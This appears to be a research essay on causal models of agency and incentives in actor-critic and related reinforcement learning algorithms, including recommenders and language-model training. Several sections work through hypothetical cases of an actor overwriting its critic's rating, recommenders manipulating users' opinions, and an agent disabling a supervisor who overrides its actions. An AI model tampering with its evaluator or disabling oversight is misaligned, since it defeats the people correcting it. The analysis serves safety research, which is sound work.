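The second variation gives the actor a third action, action 2, which earns no reward but overwrites the critic's output so that the rating reads 1. The critic is accurate and estimates 0 for action 2, but this estimate no longer reaches the actor.

| Action | Expected reward | Rating that the actor receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
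| 2 | 0 | 1 |

An actor that maximises Y takes action 2, but an agent that maximises R takes action 1. The coarse model therefore predicts no tampering, while the model with two agents predicts that the actor will tamper once it learns what action 2 does. The coarse model is no longer faithful, because the proof of its faithfulness relies on the actor receiving the critic's true estimates.

Training the critic further doesn't solve the problem, because action 2 changes the rating after the critic has produced it. When the actor takes action 2, the rating is 1 and the reward is 0, so the critic's utility is −1 whatever it outputs. If action 2 had only inflated the critic's estimate, the critic would have observed the missing reward and corrected the estimate, and the actor would have gone back to action 1.

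In this case, the actor does indeed have no incentive on the reward, but this should worry a safety researcher. The actor has an incentive on its rating, and it neglects the reward because the rating no longer tracks it. To show the tampering in the diagram, a modeller can add a node T for whether the critic's output is intact, with the path A → T → Y. The criterion then admits an incentive on T. The actor does have this incentive in the example, because action 2 would give it a rating of 0 instead of 1 if the output stayed intact.

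Everitt and colleagues discuss the same danger for advanced AI systems. They cite Stuart Russell's hypothesis that such a system would try to manipulate its objective function or human overseer to obtain reward, and interpret this as an instrumental control incentive on the objective function or the overseer's behaviour. The critic is the actor's overseer in this sense.

Replacing the actor with an agent that maximises reward wouldn't prevent every kind of tampering. If action 2 overwrote the reward signal, so that R was recorded as 1, the coarse agent would take it too. The models' predictions differ only for tampering that makes the rating differ from the reward.

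### The recommender and its model of the user

In the actor-critic system, the conclusion about incentives depended on which nodes were drawn as agents. The recommender example of Everitt and colleagues has one agent throughout, and the conclusion changes because of an arrow between mechanism variables.

When the system earns utility from actual clicks, it has an incentive to influence the opinions (H) that the user forms after seeing a post (D). Everitt and colleagues suggest that emotional users may be easier to predict, so the system could raise its click rate by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

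Their redesign removes this incentive from the diagram by making the utility, U, the number of clicks predicted by a model of the user. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, and so to show posts that the user likes.

How the engineers train the user model can reverse this conclusion. In an example with invented numbers, new users click on a calm post with probability 0.5 and on a provocative post with probability 0.4. After reading provocative posts for a while, they click on the next one with probability 0.7. The engineers could train the user model on either of two kinds of data.

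| Training data for the user model | Predicted clicks, calm post | Predicted clicks, provocative post | Post shown | Post shown if provocative posts no longer changed opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of users who had already read many provocative posts | 0.5 | 0.7 | Provocative | Calm |
| Posts shown individually to new users | 0.5 | 0.4 | Calm | Calm |

With the first kind of data, the recommender shows provocative posts because they change people's opinions. If they stopped having that effect, the click probability estimated from new records would be 0.4, and the retrained recommender would switch to calm posts. This dependence is the path ~H → ~U → ~D that Kenton and colleagues identify. With the second kind of data, the predictions don't include the effect on opinions, so the path is absent.

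The influence diagram is the same for both, and its conclusion is strictly correct for both. In any single run, the predicted clicks for a provocative post are 0.7 under the first model, whatever happens to the user's opinions. Giving H a different value wouldn't change the recommender's utility, so there is no instrumental control incentive as defined. The mechanised causal graph shows whether the recommender would have learned another policy if its posts had influenced people differently. A designer who wants to prevent manipulation needs to know this, because the first recommender has learned to show provocative posts whether or not it benefits within a run.

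### A user model that preserves the verdict

Kenton and colleagues accept that the original verdict may hold if the engineers build the user model differently, and suggest this is what Everitt and his co-authors probably had in mind. They refer for details to an earlier paper, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, in which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose training an agent only on those effects of its actions that don't pass through a protected part of the environment, called the delicate state. This state is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. A user's preferences are an example.

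The method replaces the delicate state, Z, with a baseline value when it calculates the agent's utility. The agent then maximises

E[U if the agent takes action a and Z has its baseline value].

The baseline can come from a trusted policy, a forecast of how Z would develop naturally, or the current value of Z. Farquhar and colleagues say the redesigned recommender uses the last of these, because it scores posts against a frozen model of the user's preferences. They require that the action not affect the baseline, even indirectly. The training objective then contains no path from the action through Z to the utility, so there is no incentive to control Z.

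A user model trained on past clicks violates the spirit of this requirement. The earlier posts that shaped those clicks came from the recommender or one like it, so the baseline already contains the influence it was meant to exclude. A diagram of a single run doesn't show this problem because it leaves out the earlier posts.

A small simulated task from Farquhar and colleagues shows what the method changes. An agent has to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent trained with the person's position held at its current value takes the long path, because under that assumption the short path is blocked and earns nothing. If the person is already in the river for some other reason,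 this agent takes the short path.

The test based on mechanism variables supports this description. If pushing no longer moved the person, the ordinary agent would learn to take the long path, so its policy depends on how its actions affect the person's position. The agent with the protected objective would still take the long path if the person was in the way and the short path if not, so its policy doesn't depend on whether it can move them.

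The same method would remove the incentive to tamper in the actor-critic example. If the engineers calculated the actor's rating as though the critic's output were always intact, the three actions would get ratings of 0.1, 0.6 and 0, and the actor would take action 1. The engineers would need to know which part of the system to protect and have access to the critic's true estimates.

Experiments alone can't determine the effects that the method needs, except for those within a single time step, so Farquhar and colleagues rely on a simulator or further assumptions. An engineer who uses an approximation could still look for unwanted influence by retraining the recommender on simulated users who react differently to its posts and checking whether its policy changes.

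Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee that the user's preferences stay the same. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever topics they see. The recommenders learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps copies of the best ones replaced the worst. Preferences drifted less when the researchers scored the recommenders for this selection using a baseline instead of the users' current preferences, and there was no meaningful loss of accuracy. All three kinds of baseline gave similar results. But preferences still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

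## Does the answer hold for the algorithms people use?

The game graph with two agents fits only some of the algorithms that people call actor-critic. In the single-step model, the actor's utility is the critic's estimate, and some algorithms do train the actor to raise that estimate. Others train it on the rewards it receives and use the critic only to reduce noise. For those, the reward itself is the actor's utility, so the puzzle about the missing incentive doesn't arise. Many popular algorithms lie between the two. (The calculations with the running example below are not in the published papers.)

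### An actor that maximises the critic's estimate

The clearest case is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions such as the force a motor applies. The actor is a neural network with parameters θ that maps a state s to an action μ(s). In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, its update is

θ ← θ + α × ∇Q(s, μ(s)),

where α is the step size and ∇ is the direction in which a change to θ raises the estimate fastest. The reward doesn't appear in this update, only in the critic's. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a later algorithm, keeps this structure but uses the lower of two critics' estimates and adds a bonus for random behaviour.

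These algorithms match the arrows of the single-step model. The actor responds to ~S and ~R only through ~Q, and its utility is Y.

The "vanilla" actor-critic algorithm of Zheng and colleagues belongs here too, although its update looks different. The algorithm samples an action and makes that action more likely in proportion to the critic's estimate for it, so the update still depends on the critic.

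### A critic that serves only as a baseline

Sutton and Barto, in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), don't count a method as actor-critic if its learned value function is only a baseline. The update in such a method is

θ ← θ + α × (R − b) × ∇log π(A),

where π(A) is the probability that the actor gave to the action it took. The baseline b is a prediction of the reward from the state alone, made without knowing the action. An action that earns more than predicted becomes more likely.

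On average, the baseline doesn't change the direction of the update. Its average contribution is −b times the sum of π(a) × ∇log π(a) over all actions. Each term equals ∇π(a), and these gradients sum to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

Suppose the actor in the running example takes action 1 with probability t. Averaged over both actions, the update to t is proportional to (0.6 − b) − (0.1 − b) = 0.5, whatever the baseline b. The baseline does affect the noise. At t = 0.5, the variance of a single update is 1.15 with b = 0, 0.66 with b at the average reward of 0.35, and about 373 with b = 10. A bad baseline can therefore make learning slow or erratic, but it doesn't change which action the average update favours.

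This changes the mechanised causal graph. With the baseline held fixed, the actor still adapts to ~S and ~R, so both have direct arrows to ~A. The arrow from ~R is terminal because the actor still responds to the reward when the reward no longer affects the critic, but stops responding when the action has no effects. So the actor's utility is R. The one-agent diagram, A → S → R, no longer depends on an accurate critic, and a modeller can leave the critic out.

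The actor still has to keep trying both actions, since it learns nothing about an action it never takes. In softmax, a common design, the update is proportional to t(1 − t). The average slope is then 0.125 at t = 0.5 but only 0.005 at t = 0.01, so an actor that has almost stopped taking action 1 recovers very slowly.

The other condition is that the action must not affect the baseline. Suppose action 2 earns no reward but overwrites the critic's prediction with −1 before the update. Its score is then 0 − (−1) = 1, which is higher than action 1's score for any baseline from 0 to 0.6, so the actor learns to take action 2. The actor gains here by lowering the critic's output, whereas in the earlier tampering example it gained by raising it.

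### Bootstrapped estimates

Most tasks have many steps, and waiting for all the rewards makes the updates noisy. Many algorithms therefore bootstrap, which means that they replace the later rewards with the critic's forecast of them. In the simplest version, the actor learns from

δ = R + γ × V(S′) − V(S),

where V is the critic's value for a state, S′ is the next state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The last term is a baseline, but V(S′) depends on the action and is part of what the actor learns to raise.

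A small change to the running example shows what this does to the arrows. Let the reward arrive one step after the state, with no discount, so that the critic forecasts it from the state. Popular algorithms blend forecast and reward with a weight λ between 0 and 1, and the actor's score, apart from the baseline, is

(1 − λ) × V(S′) + λ × R.

Suppose the critic swaps the two states' values, giving state 0 a value of 1 and state 1 a value of 0. Actions 0 and 1 then score 0.9 and 0.4 on the forecast alone, and 0.1 and 0.6 on the reward alone. The blended score of action 1 exceeds that of action 0 by λ − 0.5, so the actor chooses correctly only if λ is above 0.5.

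At λ = 0, the actor responds directly to ~S and to the critic's rule, but to ~R only through the critic. At λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline. For λ between 0 and 1, all three mechanisms have arrows to ~A, and the actor's utility is a mixture of reward and forecast.

In his master's thesis, *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2024), Ånestrand derives a diagram of this kind from the learning rule itself. He first draws a graph of the whole training process, with arrows that show how each step's data change the mechanisms. From this he derives a second graph of the system after learning has settled. For the one-step algorithm in Sutton and Barto's textbook, which trains on δ, every mechanism has an arrow to both the actor's rule and the critic's rule. The main difference from the single-step model is that the state and reward mechanisms have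 direct arrows to the actor.

The thesis marks δ as a utility for both the actor and the critic. The actor raises δ, while the critic brings it closer to zero, and Ånestrand admits that this stretches the usual meaning of a utility node. Under the grouping rule in Algorithm 2, sharing this node would also make the actor and the critic count as one agent. Giving the critic a separate utility node, such as −δ², would keep the two apart.

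Even −δ² only approximates what the critic optimises. Wen and colleagues explain that critics in practice use a "semi-gradient", which adjusts V(S) towards the target but leaves out the effect of that adjustment on V(S′). Ånestrand sets out the causal structure but doesn't derive where training converges, so we can't tell from his graph whether the system settles on the better action.

| Use of the critic | Examples | What the actor learns to raise | Direct arrows into ~A from the environment and the critic |
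|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | DDPG, SAC | The critic's estimate | The critic's rule |
| Forecast of later rewards | One-step actor-critic | Reward received plus forecast | ~S, ~R and the critic's rule |
| Baseline only | Policy gradient with a baseline | The reward | ~S and ~R |

### How close trained critics come to a best response

For the first two designs, the one-agent model still needs a good critic. The game graph assumes that the critic plays a best response, but most algorithms update the actor before the critic has reached one. *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAC and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another widely used algorithm, update the actor and the critic at the same time. Each improves a little against the other's previous version. If this converges, it ideally reaches a Nash equilibrium.

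The usual remedy is to let the critic learn much faster than the actor, an arrangement known as two-timescale learning, which Konda and Tsitsiklis (2000) analysed in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*. The actor then changes the policy slowly enough that the critic has almost settled before each change. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) uses the same method for several learners that play games together, because simultaneous adaptation can make the critic's estimates inaccurate and bias the actor's next changes.

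Konda and Tsitsiklis also showed that the critic needs to represent only what affects the actor's update. In the running example, a critic of the kind they recommend outputs −0.25 for action 0 and 0.25 for action 1 when the actor tries both equally often. Each estimate is off by 0.35, but the difference between them, 0.5, is correct, so the actor moves in the right direction. A critic that output (0.35, 0.34) would be closer to the truth on both actions but would wrongly rank action 0 higher. The one-agent model's assumption that the critic is accurate is therefore sufficient but stronger than necessary.

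*Decision-Aware Actor-Critic with Function Approximation and Theoretical Guarantees* (2023) is motivated by this gap between accuracy and usefulness, and trains the actor and critic on a joint objective derived from a lower bound. The actor maximises this objective and the critic minimises it. A diagram of that system would need a different utility for the critic, since W measures only accuracy.

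A critic also needs data about both actions to be fast. Suppose each visit to an action removes a tenth of the error in its estimate, so that seven visits roughly halve the error. Seven visits to action 1 take about 14 steps if the actor takes it half the time, but about 700 if the actor takes it once in a hundred steps. The critic may then no longer be fast compared with the actor.

DDPG and SAC reduce this problem by training the critic on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. This helps only with actions in the buffer. If the buffer contains both actions, the best estimates are (0.1, 0.6) even when the actor now takes only action 0. The low-reward equilibrium then disappears, and the critic satisfies the accuracy assumption of Jørgensen and colleagues.

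With neural networks, errors remain because adjusting the estimate for one action also changes the estimates for others. Wen and colleagues note that such critics violate the compatibility condition that would make the actor's update match the true policy gradient. An actor that maximises the estimate also tends to favour actions the critic overrates. If one critic mistakenly outputs (0.7, 0.6) for two actions and a second outputs (0.1, 0.6), taking the lower estimate for each action, as SAC does, restores the right choice. This method fails if both critics make the same mistake.

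The process may also never settle. Prakash and colleagues extend the one-step problem of Zheng and colleagues and show that simultaneous updates cycle, even with a faster critic. The agent-finding experiments compare settled behaviour before and after an intervention, so they would have no stable rule to measure in such a system.

### Algorithms that make the actor a leader

If the actor's update accounted for the critic's response, as a first mover's would, the low-reward equilibrium would disappear. Several researchers have tested updates that include an extra term for that response, with mixed results.

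Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a robot walk. With the actor as leader, their versions of vanilla actor-critic, DDPG and SAC matched or beat the originals on every task. On pole balancing, the leader version of vanilla actor-critic did better with one critic update per actor update than the original did with 80. The gains over SAC were smaller, and the researchers suggest this is because SAC's bonus for randomness already makes its components interact more stably.

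Wen and colleagues found less benefit. In three runs of a simple four-room navigation task, their leader version performed about as well as one ordinary actor-critic method and worse than their own alternative. On three continuous control tasks, with five runs each, it performed about as well as SAC. One reason is that, in the theory, the leader must account for how its policy changes the critic's training data, but their sample-based estimate omits that effect.

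Their alternative, Residual Actor-Critic, trains a second critic on the first one's errors. The actor receives extra credit for going where the first critic's estimates are too low, and less where they are too high. This version learned faster than SAC on all three control tasks. This result suggests that an actor can get closer to maximising the true reward without reasoning as a leader, if something corrects the critic's bias.

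Prakash and colleagues attribute the weak results of earlier leader algorithms to numerical instability. The extra term requires the inverse of a very large matrix of second derivatives, and the usual approximation can go badly wrong. Their algorithm uses a more stable approximation and updates the critic many times for each actor update. It matched or outperformed PPO on a range of control tasks. The convergence proof covers only critics that are linear in their parameters, and it guarantees convergence only to a point that meets the necessary conditions for a local solution.

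These algorithms also add a stabilising constant to the matrix, and its size affects how much first-mover reasoning they do. Zheng and colleagues prove that the leader's update approaches the ordinary one as this constant grows. Prakash and colleagues report that Zheng's team set it to 500 for continuous control, while they themselves needed only 50. A modeller therefore shouldn't assume that an algorithm does first-mover reasoning just because its name contains "Stackelberg".

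In leader-follower games generally, the follower must also be able to observe what the leader has committed to (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026). A critic observes the actor through its training data, and a replay buffer holds mostly actions by earlier versions of the actor. In the single-step model with a fixed buffer, the critic's best response doesn't depend on the current actor, so the extra term is zero and the leader behaves like an ordinary actor.

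### Whether critics learn to steer the actor

A critic that chose its estimates as a first mover could underrate action 1 to keep the actor on the more predictable action 0, but ordinary updates give it no incentive to do so. They change the critic's parameters to reduce its error on the data it has, ignoring how those changes affect the data it will get later. If the critic lowers its estimate for action 1 while the actor is taking that action, its error grows, so the next updates raise the estimate again. The updates don't account for the smaller error the critic would have once the actor switched to action 0.

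Zheng and colleagues built critics that lead. With DDPG, these did better than the ordinary algorithm on every task except one walking task, but never as well as when the actor led. This is weak evidence against harmful steering, because the researchers measured the system's total reward, not whether the critic gave good actions the wrong value. The critic's training data also came from a buffer, and its update didn't account for its influence on which actions the data would contain. The update accounted only for the critic's influence on the actor's next action, which is used to compute the critic's training target.

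An outer training loop can also favour steering, even when the learner's own update does not. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied systems that change the distribution of their own inputs, as a recommender does when it changes its users' interests. They tested learners that optimise only the immediate reward, in a task where a less rewarding action now leads to higher rewards later. When an outer loop replaced the worse-scoring learners with copies of the better-scoring ones, some learners began to take that action. The outer loop had selected for the action's delayed effects, which the inner update did not take into account.

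To remedy this, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner didn't inherit the results of its own actions. Q-learning, which has no separate actor, also failed their test in some runs that had no outer loop. The absence of an incentive in the intended objective therefore didn't guarantee what training would produce.

The same thing could happen to a critic. Suppose an engineer has two training runs. In one, the critic is accurate and the actor takes action 1. In the other, the actor is stuck on action 0. If the engineer selects for smaller critic error, they will keep the stuck run, whose critic scores −0.09 against −0.24. If they compare average reward, as Zheng and colleagues do, they will keep the first run, which averages 0.6 against 0.1. Selection by critic error would therefore favour critics that keep the actor on predictable actions, even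 though no critic had calculated the benefit.

### Actors whose actions a supervisor can override

The choice of algorithm also affects how a system responds to human control. The overridable system that Langlois and Everitt described in 2021 is an example of their modified-action Markov decision process, a model in which the action carried out may differ from the one the policy chose. They found that some common algorithms ignore such changes, while others avoid, to varying degrees, changes that would lower their reward.

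The running example shows how the critic can make this difference. Suppose a supervisor replaces action 1 with action 0 nine times out of ten, and the system can disable the supervisor beforehand for a penalty of 0.1.

An actor trained on complete returns learns to disable the supervisor because its expected return is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15 with the supervisor in place and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 without it.

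DDPG can produce the opposite result. Its critic values the next state by the action the actor would choose there. If the buffer records the actions carried out, the critic learns that action 1 is worth 0.6, and it values the next state as though action 1 will be carried out. Disabling the supervisor then seems to lower the value from 0.6 to 0.5, so the actor does not disable it. If the buffer recorded the intended actions instead, the estimate for action 1 would fall to 0.15, and the actor would have the same reason to interfere as the first one.

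Therefore, not every learning algorithm produces the arrow from the override mechanism to the agent's decision rule in the earlier mechanised graph. The arrow follows from the assumption that the agent responds optimally to the real consequences of its policy. DDPG with executed actions in its buffer violates that assumption, which in this case makes the system easier to control.

### Language models with and without a critic

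Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model writes a response to a prompt, and the reward is a score for that response. In PPO, the language model is the actor, and a separate critic predicts the final score from the text so far.

The score usually arrives only when the response is complete, so this case resembles the delayed-reward version of the running example. The right diagram depends on λ, so a modeller can't choose it just from knowing that the algorithm is PPO. If λ = 1, the actor learns from the final score and the critic is a baseline, so the actor's utility is the score. With a lower λ, the actor also learns to write passages that raise the critic's forecast, whether or not they improve the finished response.

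Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no critic. The model generates several responses to the same prompt, and training makes a response more likely if it scores above the group's average. In the running example with groups of eight, the average update to t is 7/8 × 0.5, or about 0.44. This is slightly smaller than with an independent baseline because each response's own score is part of the average, but the direction is the same. The diagram is A → S → R, with one agent and no critic node.

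The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which changes how much each prompt counts. With pass-or-fail scoring, the standard deviation is about 0.5 for a prompt the model gets right half the time and 0.3 for one it gets right a tenth of the time, so the second prompt gets about 1.7 times the weight of the first. For a single prompt, the model still learns to pass more often, but across prompts its utility is no longer the simple average score.

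An algorithm without a critic may still use a learned evaluator, because the score often comes from a reward model, a network that developers train on human judgements of responses. As with the recommender trained on past clicks, the mechanised graph then contains a path ~H → ~R → ~A, where H is the human judgement. A diagram that treats the score as an ordinary variable therefore breaks the reliability rule. The path is absent when a fixed program produces the score, for example by checking the answer to a mathematics problem.

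## Is the trained policy an agent, or only the training process?

Engineers usually stop training a policy before they use it, and after that nothing that happens in its environment changes it. An agent has to adapt to the consequences of its actions, so the training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally does not. Kenton and colleagues accept this conclusion and explain it using the example of a thermostat.

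Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, it isn't an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change. The system made up of the thermostat and its design process does adapt, so it counts as an agent.

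In the running example, suppose training ends with the actor taking action 1, and the engineers then freeze it. If the environment later changes so that action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.7, the frozen actor keeps taking action 1 and earns 0.6 on average. Retraining would produce an actor that takes action 0 and earns 0.7. The chain ~S → ~Q → ~A therefore describes training. If the experimenter changes the environment only after the freeze, no mechanism responds to any other, and the two algorithms return a graph with no agents.

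That graph would be a poor guide to safety. An actor that learned to overwrite its critic's output will keep doing so after it is frozen, and only the training process explains why. Kenton and colleagues concede that considering the creation process may seem inconvenient, but argue that it is often the right choice for detecting goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to that process. But a graph that includes training predicts what retraining would produce, not how the frozen actor will react to a later change.

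### How repeated runs produce mechanism variables

The bandit derivation, which an earlier section outlined, shows where adaptation enters the graph. Treat the running example as a bandit with action X and payoff U, so that action 0 pays 1 with probability 0.1 and action 1 with probability 0.6. Suppose the learner tosses a fair coin in round one, then repeats its action if it paid and switches if it didn't. (The steps below come from Kenton and colleagues, but this learner and its numbers do not.)

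1. **Draw two rounds.** The object-level arrows are X₁ → U₁ and X₂ → U₂.
2. **Add the mechanisms.** ~U₁ and ~U₂ are the payoff probabilities, and ~X₁ and ~X₂ are the learner's decision rules. The rule in round two depends on what the learner did and received in round one, so there are arrows X₁ → ~X₂ and U₁ → ~X₂.
3. **Marginalise the first round.** This means leaving X₁ and U₁ out of the graph and averaging over their possible values. The path ~U₁ → U₁ → ~X₂ becomes a direct arrow, ~U₁ → ~X₂.
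4. **Merge the mechanisms.** ~X₁ and ~X₂ become ~X, while ~U₁ and ~U₂ become ~U. Observing ~X means observing the rule in round two, but intervening on ~X sets the rule in both rounds.
5. **Read off the graph.** It contains X → U, an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable, and ~U → ~X.

We can confirm the arrow in step 3 with a calculation. The learner takes action 1 in round two if it tried action 1 in round one and got a reward, or tried action 0 and didn't. The probability of this is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. If action 0 gave a reward with probability 0.7 instead of 0.1, this would fall to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45.

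The arrow ~U → ~X is also terminal, because the payoff has no effects in the graph to cut off. If the experimenter cuts off the choice's effect on the payoff, so that both actions pay with the same probability p, the learner takes action 1 in round two with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. ~X then no longer responds to ~U, so Algorithm 2 labels X a decision and U a utility.

The graph in step 2 has arrows from object-level variables to a mechanism, which mechanised causal graphs don't allow. Step 3 removes those arrows, and the arrow ~U → ~X in the final graph summarises the update between rounds. If someone froze the learner before round two, ~X₂ would copy ~X₁ and the final graph would have no arrow ~U → ~X, although X would still affect U in the same way.

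### Carey's objection and Everitt's reply

Everitt gave the derivation while answering Carey on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues. Carey doubted the division into object-level variables and mechanisms. He also argued that anyone applying the definition to a physical system has to know what counts as a policy, and which of its causes count as representations of the agent's influence on the world. These causes can only be representations, he wrote, because an action can't cause itself through its own effects.

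Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant that goes into battle represents a wish to protect its queen. He also asked how accurate the ant's expectations about the fight must be for this to count. He suspected that such questions have no objectively right answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to do it.

Everitt replied that evolution would have given people other reflexes in another environment. On his view, a spinal reflex therefore expresses evolution's decision, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He said the same of the ant. He also proposed a narrower category of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. A human would qualify, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably wouldn't quite qualify. He described his thoughts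 on this as half-developed.

The reply works well for reinforcement learning because training has clear rounds, engineers can record the variables in each round, and the update rule is known. For any system that learns by trial and error, the bandit derivation also answers Carey's point about representations. Payoffs in earlier rounds shape the later rule, so the learner needs only some trace of past results and doesn't have to represent what its next action will do.

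It works less well for evolution. It's unclear what counts as a round, or whether the policy belongs to an animal or its lineage, and nobody can rerun human evolution with different consequences. Inherited agency also makes the definition very inclusive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe isn't an agent, but if an engineer had picked it to fit, the rock and the engineer's search would together pass the test. The question of whether something is an agent therefore has no definite answer until someone specifies which process to include.

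Everitt gave no criterion for a proper agent. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a post by MacDermott, Fox, Everitt and colleagues, comes closer by treating adaptation as a matter of degree. It uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution (Darwinian), by experience (Skinnerian), by planning (Popperian) and by learning from others (Gregorian). For example, a species may adapt to cold by evolving warmer fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat.

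MacDermott and colleagues suggest using mechanism interventions at different timescales to measure how quickly a system adapts. An experimenter can test a trained policy this way by changing the environment after training has ended, allowing a set number of runs, and checking whether the behaviour adapts. The thermostat and the frozen actor fail this test however long the experimenter waits. MacDermott and colleagues expect language models to rank as Gregorian, partly because people can teach them some things in the prompt.

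### Adaptation without weight updates

A language model with frozen weights can behave differently from one run to the next if its prompt includes a record of earlier runs. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning when the record contains past attempts and their rewards. The record carries the results of one round into the next, as X₁ and U₁ do in the bandit.

Whether the decision rule adapts then depends on what the modeller calls the rule. The complete mapping from prompts to responses stays the same, but what the model does given its current record can change. Calling the latter the rule matches the bandit derivation, because a bandit algorithm's code doesn't change between rounds either.

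The clearest cases are models that researchers trained for this purpose. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) studied transformers pretrained on many bandit problems to predict the best action from a record of actions and rewards. In a new bandit problem, such a model builds its own record and adapts to it without any change to its weights. Its results can closely track those of Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each action with the probability that it is best.

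The models didn't use the evidence as an ideal Bayesian would, though. A Bayesian sampler should give the same action probabilities for any two records that carry the same information about the payoffs, and these models consistently failed to do so. The causal definition of an agent doesn't require Bayesian reasoning, so the models could still meet it.

An earlier result comes even closer to the required intervention because the consequences of the actions changed. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 finding by Laskin and co-workers that pretrained models improved in context, without retraining, on bandits whose best options were the opposite of those in pretraining.

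The evidence conflicts for general-purpose language models. Song and colleagues showed models their previous responses with a numerical reward for each, and instructed them to try something new, build on their best attempts, or choose between the two. Responses improved as the models saw more past attempts and rewards, on tasks that included arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and ScienceWorld, a simulated science curriculum. The researchers report that performance dropped without the rewards, and conclude that the models were maximising reward.

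Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested that conclusion by flipping the rewards in the record so that good attempts appeared bad, replacing them with random values, or removing them. A nine-billion-parameter model still did better on coding problems and ScienceWorld than it did without any record. On the coding problems, it did only slightly worse with flipped rewards than with true ones.

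In a second experiment, six models saw the same five earlier attempts at a coding problem, labelled with true, random or flipped rewards. In 213 of the 360 pairs of a model and a problem, the model did no better than it did without seeing the earlier attempts. In another 133, it improved, but true rewards helped no more than random or flipped ones. True rewards beat both in only 14 pairs. We can learn little about the effect of rewards from the 213 pairs with no improvement, so the fairer figure is 14 of the remaining 147, or about 10%.

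The rewards had some effect. Kwon and colleagues also measured how often the nine-billion-parameter model reproduced the best or the worst of ten earlier programs.

| What the model saw | Copied the worst program | Copied the best program |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| The problem and ten programs | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| The problem, ten programs and their true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |

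Showing the programs made the model more likely to copy them, especially the worst one. Adding the rewards shifted the copying away from the worst program and towards the best, as reinforcement learning would. Measured instead by the probability the model gave to each program, the effect of the reward was about 14% as large as the effect of showing the program.

Flipping the rewards in every round is a lasting change to ~R. If these models had valued the displayed reward for its own sake, they should have moved towards programs that fail, and they didn't. But a coding problem already describes what a correct program must do, so a model trying to solve it might reasonably ignore a misleading score. The experiment is therefore evidence against the displayed reward being the models' utility, but not against the models having a goal. All six models were small or mid-sized, so larger ones may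 behave differently.

A sharper test would use actions whose names reveal nothing, such as two unlabelled buttons. (This design is not in the published papers.) It would have three parts, all with frozen weights:

- In one set of sessions the buttons pay with probabilities 0.1 and 0.6, and in another set the experimenter swaps the two. If the model ends up preferring different buttons, its decision rule responds to the reward mechanism.
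- The experimenter makes both buttons pay equally often and varies how often that is. A model that chooses buttons for their payoff should stop responding. If its preference still changes, something other than the pursuit of payoff explains part of the first result.
- The experimenter erases the record after every round. If the adaptation disappears, it depended on the record.

Song and colleagues note that in earlier work on bandit tasks, general-purpose language models often needed outside help and still couldn't compete with standard algorithms.

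### What robust adaptation requires

A person who hears that it is freezing outside can put on a coat before feeling the cold. Trial and error can't explain this kind of adaptation, because the person responds to a description of the change. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves what a system must have learned if it can reliably adapt in this way.

They consider a system that learns which change has occurred but can't retrain. Each change is either a local intervention or a random mixture of local interventions. A local intervention alters a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables, for example by fixing its value. The system's regret is how far its expected utility after the change falls below that of the best policy.

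The central idea of the proof is that an observer can calculate a probability from the point at which a policy switches decisions. For example (the numbers are not from the paper), suppose a system bets on which side the cheese is, and gets 1 for a correct bet and 0 otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Someone then announces that with probability m they will move the cheese to the left, and otherwise leave it alone. The cheese is now on the right with probability (1 − m) × q, so an optimal bettor switches from right to left when this equals one half, which happens when m is about 0.44. An observer who doesn't know q can calculate it from the switch, as 0.5/(1 − 0.44), or about 0.9.

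Richens and Everitt extend this to whole causal models. If a system responds optimally to every mixture of local interventions, an observer can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence utility (Theorem 1). This holds for almost all decision problems, except those with finely tuned probabilities. If the system has some regret, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small regrets the error grows in proportion to the regret (Theorem 2). In the betting example, a system with a regret of up to 0.1 might switch anywhere between m = 0.39 and m = 0.50, so the observer's estimate of q could be anything from 0.82 to 1. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after such interventions (Theorem 3).

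Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them by making random decisions and watching the outcomes. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

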